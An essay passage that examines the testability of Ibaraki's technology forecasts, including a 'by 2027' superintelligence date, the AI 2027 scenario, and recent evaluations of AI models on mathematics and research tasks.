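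His more recent forecasts are about the pace of technology as a whole. According to YPO's *EDGE 2025*, a summary of a talk he gave to that network of chief executives, he predicted a "double exponential rate of innovation" over the next five to ten years. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity doubles in a fixed time, say every two years, whereas in double exponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the next doublings might take one year and then six months. Timing the doublings would test this for a measurable quantity, such as the computing power that a dollar buys. The forecast can't be tested as worded because "innovation" has no unit.

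The same summary places an "inflection point" both in the present and within the next five years. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction of its bend, and neither kind of exponential curve has one. Ibaraki presumably means a turning point, as business speakers usually do. But he had already placed one for financial services in 2016, and the publicity for his talks announced a global one in 2020. Used this often, the term doesn't help an executive decide when to act.

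In 2025 the podcast host Diana Daniels interviewed Ibaraki about artificial superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. In her notes for the episode, *Will Superintelligent AI Take Over Leadership Roles*, she wrote that superintelligence could redefine leadership, work and humanity "potentially by 2027". She didn't attribute that date to Ibaraki in the notes and published no transcript with them, so it shouldn't be counted as his forecast on this evidence.

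The date was already familiar from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that ends either in human extinction or in a permanent concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance. They also describe a sequel in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, after the United States and China agree to hold it back. The later date is what Kokotajlo's team thinks should happen, not a sign that they now expect slow progress.

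The 2027 forecast, whoever made it, is more testable than most of what Ibaraki has said about the future. It would come true if AI systems clearly outperformed the best human specialists in nearly all fields, including at work without predetermined right answers, such as choosing a research question or running a company. High exam scores or superhuman results in one subject wouldn't be enough.

AI has come closest in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. Yet the following month *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the research group Epoch AI, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees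 on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

That is well short of superintelligence, at least among models that outsiders can test. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The forecast has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost thirteen months if it means before the year ends.
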